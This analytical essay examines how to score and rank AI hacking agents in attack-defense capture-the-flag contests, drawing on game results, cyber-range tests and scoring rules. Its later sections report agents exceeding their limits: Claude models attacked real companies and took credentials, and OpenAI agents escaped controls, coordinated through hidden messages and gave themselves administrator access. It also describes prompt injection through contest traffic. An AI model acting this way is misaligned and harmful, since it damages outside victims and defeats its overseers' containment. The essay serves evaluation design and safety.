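The two teams in a game received identical vulnerable machines. Each team's defending agent had full control of the team's own machine, while its attacking agent started with only the address of the other team's machine. Each game lasted 15 minutes. A team could earn 100 points for a first flag, 200 for a second flag that required full control of the rival's machine, and up to 200 more for keeping its own services available.

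These games were much smaller than a DEF CON final. All 23 lasted a total of 5 hours and 45 minutes, less than the first day of play in 2025. Flags were not replaced every tick, so an exploit that worked in the second minute earned no more than one that worked in the fourteenth. With only two teams, neither could copy the other's exploit and use it on a third team.

Counting each team in each game separately gives 46 deployments. The attacking agent got into the rival's machine in 13 of them, or 28.3 percent. The defending agent patched at least one flaw in 25, or 54.3 percent. Defense looks much easier on these figures, but many of the patches came with broken services:

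| What counts as a successful defense | Deployments, of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found a flaw | 28 | 60.9% |
| Patched a flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both, and no rival got in | 7 | 15.2% |

The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and lost availability points as a result. Without availability checks, more than twice as many defenses would have counted as successful in the trial.

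#### What the patches achieved

Balassone and colleagues list the result of every game, so it is possible to compare the deployments that patched something with those that didn't:

| | Patched (25) | Did not patch (21) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept all 200 availability points | 11 (44%) | 14 (67%) |
| Average availability points | 153 | 167 |
| A rival got in | 8 (32%) | 5 (24%) |

The teams that patched had less reliable services, and rivals broke into them slightly more often. These differences are small enough to be chance. The extra break-ins also don't show that patching made a machine easier to attack, because a flaw that is easy for a defender to find is also easy for an attacker to find, and some patches may have come after the break-in. But there is no evidence in the results that the agents' patches kept anyone out.

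A team that did nothing would presumably have kept its 200 availability points in most games, and only five of the 46 deployments finished with more than 200. An idle system would also have come third in the Cyber Grand Challenge. In both contests, a bad patch lost more points than leaving a flaw unpatched, because the attack usually never came.

Twelve of the 23 games were draws, ten of them 200 to 200. Balassone and colleagues attribute three of the eleven wins to captured flags, but in two of those, each team captured one flag and the winner was ahead only because its services had stayed up. Captured flags decided only one game, in which one team took both flags and won 350 to 100 despite worse availability.

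#### Is attack or defense easier for an agent?

Balassone and colleagues tested the claim that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Its proponents argue that an attacker needs only one working exploit and can keep trying after failures, whereas a defender has to stop every attack without breaking anything. The researchers found no significant difference between the 28.3 percent rate for attackers and either of the stricter rates for defenders, which they read as near-parity.

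The sample is too small to support that conclusion. For patches that kept services available, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 14 points in the defenders' favor to 22 points in the attackers'. The two teams in a game also faced the same machine, so the 46 deployments provide less information than 46 independent trials would.

The rates also depend heavily on the setup. Defenders began with full control while attackers had only an address, and the 15-minute limit cut off attacks that needed several steps. In a 16-hour final, attackers would have had time to finish many of those attacks, and defenders to repair their mistakes.

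The agents were not fully autonomous either. People had to step in when attacking agents kept failing with one connection tool, and the agents didn't always follow the advice. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software, and the paper urges defenders to adopt open-source software of this kind. That is a reason to be careful with its conclusions, though the published results don't make the software look especially good.

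### The agent that won LiveCTF matches

The best-known AI result at the 2025 final came from LiveCTF, a puzzle tournament held within the final. Blue Water won the tournament in five matches, and its agent solved the challenge on its own in three of them, according to SRLabs. The team's player started the agent at the beginning of each match, then worked on the challenge by hand as well. In one match, the player was still working after the agent had solved the challenge and submitted the flag. The team and the commentators noticed at about the same time.

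Blue Water had published little about the agent by that October. SRLabs gathered from the video streams that it was based on Devin, a commercial AI software engineer, and that about ten copies were running at once. So in each match, Blue Water's opponent raced alone against one person and about ten agents. Some players felt this was close to cheating, but the rules allowed it.

Georgia Tech reported that the agent completed one challenge in record time and that the organizers recognized the team's effort at the closing ceremony. Luna Tong, a Blue Water player, said the team was surprised that the agent worked so well.

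LiveCTF suits an agent better than the main game because the puzzles are short, the organizers announce the category beforehand, and nobody patches the program during a match. Three wins against finalists are strong evidence that by August 2025 an agent could solve short, hard puzzles faster than excellent players, but they don't show whether it could have kept a service running all weekend.

### Other puzzle contests

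Claude's results in the spring of 2025 depended heavily on the difficulty of the puzzles. In March it solved 19 of 20 challenges in a Hack The Box contest between AI agents and people, but placed 30th of 161 teams because the puzzles were so easy that only speed separated the leaders. It came fourth among the eight AI teams, and the software that Balassone and colleagues used came first. Three weeks later, Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF, a much harder contest, despite many attempts. It also entered the DEF CON qualifier that April.

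Include Security reports that by December 2025, agents could apparently solve the cryptography challenges at hxp, another difficult contest, without help. In April 2026, the firm still judged that AI could not solve most of the challenges in contests like hxp and the DEF CON finals on its own. Players from Organizers, the team that finished twelfth in the 2025 final, told the firm that the top contests still had enjoyable hard challenges that language models could not solve.

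Many puzzle contests use dynamic scoring, in which a challenge is worth fewer points as more teams solve it. If every team's agent solves the same ten challenges, those ten soon earn almost nothing, and the others decide the winner. An agent that solves half the challenges may therefore contribute much less than half of a good team's points.

People who use AI have also done better than AI alone. An autonomous "AI hacker" placed 18th in the general division at the Codegate finals in Seoul in July 2026, according to *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026). The article credits the winners' success to how they combined several AI models. Codegate was apparently a puzzle contest, since the article attributes the agent's rank to its trouble with complex problems.

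*The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar split a month later. AI-assisted teams solved Hack The Box challenges faster, but the best human team solved more of them.

DEF CON held a separate contest for agents in August 2026. Under the rules in AI Village's *HalCTF*, teams of up to five people prepared an agent that had to work alone for a fixed period. The first agent to solve a challenge got the most points for it. The agents attacked challenges set by the organizers rather than each other, so this contest was also closer to the qualifier than to the finals.

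### What agents did in the 2026 qualifier

The Benevolent Bureau of Birds allowed AI in the 2026 qualifier as long as people led the work. Teams declared how they used it. The joint Brazilian team described by CloudLabs UFSCar declared that people led its work with help from AI. It solved 20 challenges and placed 28th of 686 teams.

"Human-led" is difficult to define. A player who asks an agent to check one calculation is clearly leading. In LiveCTF the year before, Blue Water's player started the agent and worked alongside it, but the agent solved three challenges without using the player's work. An organizer who adopted the same rule would have to decide whether that counts as human-led, and would have trouble checking what a team did in a hotel suite.

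In the Brazilian team's account, an agent helped with one puzzle and wasted time on another. In night-owl, players had to find a message in a radio recording that supposedly came from a classroom quiz system. An agent found a pattern that fitted the signal but was wrong, and the team accepted it for a while. When the players ran out of ideas, they handed the search to agents, which tried many combinations without success.

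The agents worked from the players' mistaken assumption that the signal had to identify the students, as a real quiz system would. The signal held only the message, in a simpler code than anyone had tried. More computing didn't help, because neither the players nor the agents questioned the assumption.

The other puzzle consisted of photographs of paper strips with fragments of network traffic on them. Many people typed in the characters by hand through the night, but a key part was still missing. Henrique Marcomini, a former UFSCar student, noticed that a checksum elsewhere in the data could narrow down the missing characters. This worked only if the team knew the exact second a server had sent its reply, and the first two guesses were wrong. Another player then asked an agent to work out the time from the surrounding traffic, and its answer was correct.

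That agent did a well-defined piece of reasoning that two people had failed at, but a person had the idea that made it useful. CloudLabs UFSCar describes only two puzzles, and the teams that did best may have used their agents very differently. It is unclear whether the Birds kept the same rule for the August finals, or how much agents did there.

### Cyber ranges at the end of 2026

The 2025 results are already out of date. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would have grown about tenfold between the August 2025 final and December 2026. Two models released in spring 2026 were well above the trend.

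AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to break into one machine after another. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in.

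Two OpenAI models have solved Zero Energy without human help, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

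The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which would be unlikely if its true success rate on this range were below about 78 percent. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised AISI. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now.

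The models had their cyber safeguards switched off, so the public versions might not get the same results. A mistake in the setup also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. If the mistake affected both models, neither point explains why the older one never succeeded.

The more important limitation for attack-defense is that nobody was defending the network. AISI had written that its earlier ranges lacked active defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alerts, and Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching Zero Energy. No opponent patched a hole after Astra had used it or reused Astra's exploit against it. Astra also had no services of its own to patch and keep running, a task the agents in the 23 games did badly.

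Time also matters less on a range than in the finals. Five hours and 18 minutes is about 64 five-minute ticks, and a finalist that stole no flags for that long would be far behind any team with a working exploit. But an agent as capable as Astra might produce its first exploit in a final much sooner, because a service there usually requires only one break-in and Zero Energy requires a series of them.

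Tests on real products give a less one-sided picture of the same models. The security company Irregular asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra at least doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's solve rate at every difficulty level except the highest, where neither solved anything. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. On a separate set of longer attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's success rate averaged 59 percent, up from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still failed in about two of every five attempts, even with no opponent trying to stop it.

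## Ranking AI attack agents with these rules

Anyone ranking AI agents with an attack-defense game must first decide what to measure. If the concern is newly discovered flaws, the game should test how well an agent finds and exploits a flaw without seeing anyone else's attack. If the concern is how fast a working exploit spreads, it should test how quickly agents copy exploits. A company that wants one agent to probe some systems and protect others needs to measure attack and defense together.

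The choice of scoring rule can reverse a result. In the 23 games that Balassone and colleagues ran, both teams used the same agent. Team 1 would have ranked first by flags, with five captured to Team 2's two, but Team 2 won nine of the eleven games that had a winner, each time because its services had stayed up more.

### Setting the rules

| Rule | Original attack skill | Speed of copying | Attack and defense together |
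|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Release it after the service closes | Release it at once | Release it at once |
| Patches | Private | Private | Private |
| Tick length | Long compared with an agent's delays | Shorter than the differences in copying time | Short enough for a slow patch to lose flags |
| Limits on patching | Organizers do the patching | Organizers do the patching | Few bytes and few submissions |
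| New services | Flaws that an agent can find | Flaws too hard to find in the time | Flaws that a small patch can fix |

To test how quickly agents copy exploits, the organizers can launch the first attack themselves, since an agent that copies well may have nothing to copy if they wait for another agent to attack. They send the same exploit to every agent's service at the same moment and measure how long each agent takes to use it against another agent's service.

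An agent that reads recorded traffic is reading text its rivals wrote, so a rival can put instructions in its traffic and hope the agent follows them. This is called prompt injection. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) cites a test in which it worked on an agent using GPT-4, now a very old model, in roughly 24 percent of 1,054 cases. The organizers should say beforehand whether they allow prompt injection, because a ban would help agents that are easy to mislead.

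Keeping patches private suits all three questions, because an agent could otherwise install a rival's patch and get credit for a defense it did not write. Public patches would be better for testing whether agents can find holes in a repaired program.

Five-minute ticks can hide large differences between fast agents. Suppose one agent copies an exploit in 40 seconds and another takes four minutes. With five-minute ticks, both are ready for the next tick and capture the same flags. With one-minute ticks, the slower agent misses three ticks. But short ticks make delays outside the agent matter more. Balassone and colleagues report that limits on how often they could call the model slowed their agents, and a ranking of original attack skill shouldn't depend on those limits.

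As with human teams, byte limits should be the same for every service. Agents also need a limit on the number of patches they submit, because an agent could probe the organizers' tests with hundreds of variations overnight.

Every agent should have the same computing budget, set in dollars if the question is what an attacker could get for a given sum. Otherwise one entrant can run ten copies of its agent against another's single copy, as Blue Water did in LiveCTF. The ranking should also name the framework, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, because a model that finishes last in one framework might do much better in another. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) found that results in attack-defense games varied by up to a factor of 2.6 depending on which model was paired with which framework.

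The simplest rule on human help is to allow none after the game starts. If people have to restart a crashed agent, they should record what they typed and when. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that let teams work with a model, run an autonomous agent, or do both. A flag counted only if the team supplied complete logs. A team got no credit for a challenge if its logs showed the right flag but not how it was found.

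The services have to be new because the code for many past finals is online, along with players' explanations, and an agent can remember an exploit even when the flags change every tick. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which agents solved 14.4 percent of a reused set of challenges but only 6.3 percent of those in live competitions. Some of that gap may be because the live challenges were harder. But the same study found that web search raised one agent's score from 12.59 to 24.07 percent, and several of the flags came from published solutions.

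### Four agents under four sets of rules

The placings below are inferences from the written rules, and nobody has run these agents against each other. The invented game has ten teams, one service and 60 five-minute ticks. Six of the teams do nothing. The other four are AI agents:

- The finder has a working exploit and a working patch from tick 11.
- The copier finds nothing itself, but once it has seen an attack it can use it and block it from the next tick.
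- The patcher repairs its service at tick 11 and never attacks.
- The breaker has the same exploit as the finder at the same time, but its patch stops its own service from working and it never fixes the mistake.

The calculation leaves out King of the Hill. It also reduces the 2013 penalty from 19 points to 9, because each team has nine rivals. It assumes the copier can start at tick 14 under the 2013 delay and at tick 51 under the 2018 rules, when the organizers released traffic late. The 2013 figures are gains from the starting score, and the 2016 figures cover ticks 11 to 60.

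| Rules | Finder | Copier | Patcher | Breaker | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 980 | 869 | 50 | 480 | Finder, copier, breaker, patcher |
| 2016 | 16,333 | 16,100 | 9,800 | 0 | Finder, copier, patcher, breaker |
| 2018 | 800 | 152 | 400 | 349 | Finder, patcher, breaker, copier |
| 2020, all attacks open | 700 | 685 | 350 | 300 | Finder, copier, patcher, breaker |
| 2020, all attacks hidden | 700 | 0 | 350 | 306 | Finder, patcher, breaker, copier |
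| 2020, only the finder hides | 529 | 693 | 350 | 307 | Copier, finder, patcher, breaker |

Under the Legitimate Business Syndicate's 2013 rules, the breaker loses nine points a tick for failed checks, the same number it would have lost to theft if it had left the flaw open. It keeps everything it steals, so it easily beats the patcher even though its own service is down for 50 ticks.

The 2016 formula multiplies a team's attack bonus by its availability, so the breaker scores zero, while the six idle teams score 5,000 each over the same period. LegitBS may have changed details of the formula for DEF CON, but any version that multiplies by availability would put the breaker last.

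Under Order of the Overflow's 2018 rules, the organizers test the breaker's patch and reject it. The breaker's service keeps running with the flaw, so the finder steals from it every tick and the breaker earns no defense points. The copier comes last because it has only ten ticks to use what it learns. These rules best separate finding from copying, with the finder scoring 800 and the copier 152.

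Whether the patcher ranks above the breaker is less certain that year. With only one service, no team can reach 100 defense points, the minimum that Order of the Overflow later used when scaling scores. If that minimum applies, the patcher's score falls to 200 and the breaker passes it. With several services, the minimum would matter much less.

Under the 2020 rules, the ranking depends on which agents hide their attacks. The finder can keep its own attacks secret by using the stealth port, but the breaker has the same exploit. If the breaker attacks openly, the copier learns the exploit from it and wins. The finder's rank therefore depends partly on another agent's choice, which the finder can't predict.

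### The effect of the opponents

Now suppose that the six idle teams all patch at tick 11, and the four agents behave exactly as before. These are the scores under the 2013 rules:

| Agent | Six idle opponents | Six patching opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | 980 | 62 |
| Copier | 869 | 23 |
| Patcher | 50 | 50 |
| Breaker | 480 | −438 |

The finder's lead over the patcher falls from 930 points to 12. The patcher rises from fourth to second of the four agents, and the breaker falls from third to last. Most of the breaker's success came against teams that never patched, so an agent that looks strong against such teams may do poorly against a competent defender.

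Changing the network used in a contest can also reverse the ranking. *No One Architecture Fits All* (2026) compares an attack agent that learned by trial and error in simulated networks with one built on language models. On a network of 100 machines, the trained agent scored 81.0 percent and the language-model agent 50.5 percent. On a network of 1,010 machines, the trained agent scored zero and the language-model agent 55.0 percent.

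#### Reference defenders

Organizers can reduce this problem by testing every agent against the same defenders, which makes the agents' results comparable even if they never play each other. A useful set might include one defender that never patches, one that patches half an hour after the first theft, one that patches before anybody attacks, and one that copies other teams' patches. The organizers can write the patches for the second and third beforehand and install them at the set times.

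The main drawback is the amount of work, because the organizers need a correct patch for every flaw, and an agent may find a flaw that nobody planted. Scripted defenders also don't react to what the attacker does. Once developers know how the defenders behave, they can tune their agents to beat them, so the organizers have to keep some defenders secret and replace them regularly.

An AI agent can serve as a reference opponent that reacts. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), a study of simulated teams guarding an area against flying intruders, used the same team of AI intruders against every team of defenders. It reports that the intruders chose to attack in 73 to 89 percent of their answers, depending on the defenders and the number of intruders, so using the same opponent doesn't guarantee the same behavior. The researchers stored every response with a record of the code, model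 and settings so that others could check what each team had faced.

Reference opponents can also become unavailable. Developers withdraw old models, and in June 2025 Hack The Box closed the platform that Balassone and colleagues were using, which limited them to 23 games.

One reference entrant should do nothing, like the idle system in Fuzyll's rescoring of the Cyber Grand Challenge. Any agent that can't beat it gains nothing from its patches and exploits.

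#### Many copies of one model

A contest with ten agents may have far fewer than ten independent opponents if most of them use the same model. Suppose each agent has a 30 percent chance of finding a particular flaw. If the ten searches are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent. If either all ten agents find the flaw or none do, the chance stays at 30 percent.

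Real agents are probably somewhere in between. Milner and colleagues cite CyBiasBench, a study of 630 sessions in which each of five agents concentrated on a few of ten attack families regardless of the prompt. In the 23 games, where every agent used one model, no attacker broke into either of the two machines that had a database flaw known as SQL injection. The defenders had noticed a flaw on those machines every time. There were only four attempts, but this is the kind of result to expect when attackers share a weakness.

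If no agent attacks a flaw, an agent that left it open loses nothing. Fuzyll noticed the same gap in the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge. Systems in the qualifying event lost points for leaving known flaws unpatched, but in the final they lost points only if a rival found the flaw. Organizers of an agent contest can close this gap by running their own exploit for every planted flaw against every patch. They should also limit the number of entrants built on each model.

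### How many games to play

Suppose one agent beats another in 65 percent of games, the games are independent, and there are no draws. The stronger agent wins a seven-game series if it wins at least four games. Its chances of winning exactly four, five, six and seven games are 27, 30, 18 and 5 percent, which add up to 80 percent, so the weaker agent wins about one series in five.

| Games played | Better agent wins 55% of games | Wins 65% | Wins 80% |
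|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 65% | 80% |
| 7 | 61% | 80% | 97% |
| 29 | 71% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The entries give the chance that the better agent leads at the end. An agent that wins 65 percent of the time needs 29 games for a 95 percent chance of leading, and one that wins 55 percent of the time needs about 270. A tournament can rarely separate agents that close, so it should report them as tied.

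Draws make the series longer. Only 11 of the 23 games had a winner, and at that rate an organizer would need about 61 games to get 29 with a winner. The 23 games cost $194.21 in model fees, or about $8.44 each, though a few figures are missing. At that price, 61 of these 15-minute games between two teams would cost about $515. With the same spending per agent per hour, one 16-hour game with twelve agents would cost about $3,200, and 29 of them about $94,000.

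Those 23 games also show that a short series can mislead. Team 2 won by nine games to two against an identical agent. If the sides were equal, a result at least that lopsided would happen about 6.5 percent of the time. The result could also have come from a difference between the two setups, because Balassone and colleagues didn't vary the order or swap the settings. An organizer should play some games between two copies of the same agent, swapping sides each time. If the same side keeps winning, something other than skill is affecting the score.

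Repeating a game doesn't correct a bias that every game shares. Seven games on web services mostly measure skill with web services. Order of the Overflow writes that virtually all of its mistakes as an organizer affect the outcome. A mistake in a standard setup would recur in every game. The services should change between games, and a person should check the scoring separately for each game.

### What to report beside the total

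The total should come with separate measures that let readers answer a different question from the one the organizers chose.

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| First exploits | Flaws that the agent exploited before it could have seen anyone else do so |
| Copied exploits | Flaws that it exploited only after receiving a rival's attack |
| Time to exploit | From the release of the service to the first stolen flag |
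| Time to a working patch | From release to the first patch that passes the checks and stops the organizers' exploit |
| Flags per dollar | Stolen flags divided by the full cost of running the agent |

An average time to exploit can favor the worse agent. Suppose agent A exploits three easy services in 10 minutes each and fails on two hard ones. Agent B is just as fast on the easy services and exploits the hard ones in two hours each. A's average is 10 minutes and B's is 54, even though B exploited every service that A did and two more. A better measure is the share of services each agent had exploited after 10 minutes, an hour and a day. The same applies to patches.

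Flags per dollar varies a lot by chance when flags are scarce. In the 23 games, Team 1 paid about $22 per flag and Team 2 about $41, though both ran the same software. The figure also depends on the opponents, since an exploit that costs $20 to write can capture hundreds of flags from teams that never patch. Counting first exploits per dollar would avoid that problem.

Separating first exploits from copied ones requires the agents' full logs. Milner and colleagues examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 puzzles to determine how each agent got its flag. Depending on the set of puzzles, only 62 to 87 percent of the recovered flags came with evidence of a working exploit. In other cases the agent had read an exposed flag or remembered a published solution. Counting only the flags with evidence lowered every model's score by 17 to 23 percent, and the new rankings had a correlation of 0.60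 with the old ones.

The stricter count also excluded some honest work. Human reviewers decided that agents had independently worked out 115 of the 127 flags that first appeared in their reasoning. Still, the change in rank order is a good reason to check how agents got their flags before publishing a ranking. An automated search for suspicious commands could not tell genuine exploits from unsupported flags, because it marked 28 percent of the former and 29 percent of the latter.

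### Keeping the agents inside the game

An agent in this kind of contest is told to break into other machines, so a mistake in the network can lead to a real attack. This happened several times in 2026.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag tests in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside company that ran the test environment. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, attacked the real company and took passwords and other credentials from it.

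Only six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed were involved, but neither of the two victims it had reached had noticed the break-in. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed because that search left out some tests with internet access.

The models reacted differently to signs that a target was real. One carried on, another persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and the newest one stopped. Organizers shouldn't rely on an agent to notice that a target is real. They should tell it the truth about its connections, give it an exact list of the addresses it may attack, block all others, and give fictional companies names that no real company has.

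OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in a July test broke through the controls, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to leave each other messages on an internal service they could all reach, and they shared discoveries and divided up the work. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in another test run used key material left behind by earlier agents to give themselves new administrator access.

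A contest has several shared services of this kind, such as the scoring site and the server that accepts patches. If agents can leave messages there, copies of one model could pass exploits to each other and finish together at the top. The seven-game calculation also assumes that games are independent, which would be false if files were left over from earlier games. Each agent should have its own copy of every service it can write to, and the organizers should rebuild all the machines after each game.

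Hopeless tasks made the behavior worse. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Contest organizers can avoid this by exploiting every service themselves before releasing it and giving agents a permitted way to give up.

Siddik recommends writing down the goal and limits of a test, listing every tool, password and network path the agent will have, and trying those paths before the run. Organizers should also record the traffic and decide who can stop the test and who will notify anyone affected. Whoever can stop a contest needs to watch it live, because reviewing the logs a week later would not have helped the companies involved.

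Organizers can also launch the exploits themselves, as they did in 2016 and as the Overseers Collective's *DEF CON CTF Proposal* suggested. The agents' computers then need no connection to one another, which also protects them. Yam found in *Strategies Used in Capture-the-Flag Events Contributing to Team Performance* that some human teams at DEF CON had attacked their opponents' computers as well as their services. An AI agent might try the same, and a rival agent's computer may hold passwords for a paid model account. Uploaded exploits still need limits, since they are programs the agent wrote.

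Most agents will need one outside connection, to the company that hosts their model. The organizers should test this connection as carefully as the rest of the network. OpenAI let its agents reach a single internal service for installing software, and the agents used it to get to the internet.

### Rank and absolute danger

First place means only that an agent did better than the other entrants. If every agent became twice as fast at finding flaws, their order might not change. The agent that finishes last in a strong field could be more dangerous than the winner of a weak one.

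Assessing danger requires tests with a fixed standard. The day after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that expert assessments and scores on cybersecurity tests had already suggested that models could carry out such an attack, a conclusion that didn't require knowing which model ranked first. However, Siddik warns that test scores don't estimate the risk of real attacks, because they leave out the controls around an agent. Attack-defense games are also limited because their organizers plant the flaws and hand out the addresses.

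Organizers can make their results somewhat more useful for this purpose by entering an unchanged agent from the previous contest. If it won last year and finishes last this year against the same reference defenders, the whole field has probably improved. Organizers can also publish each agent's budget, how many of the new services it exploited, and how quickly. An agent that exploits all of them within an hour deserves attention even if five others were faster.
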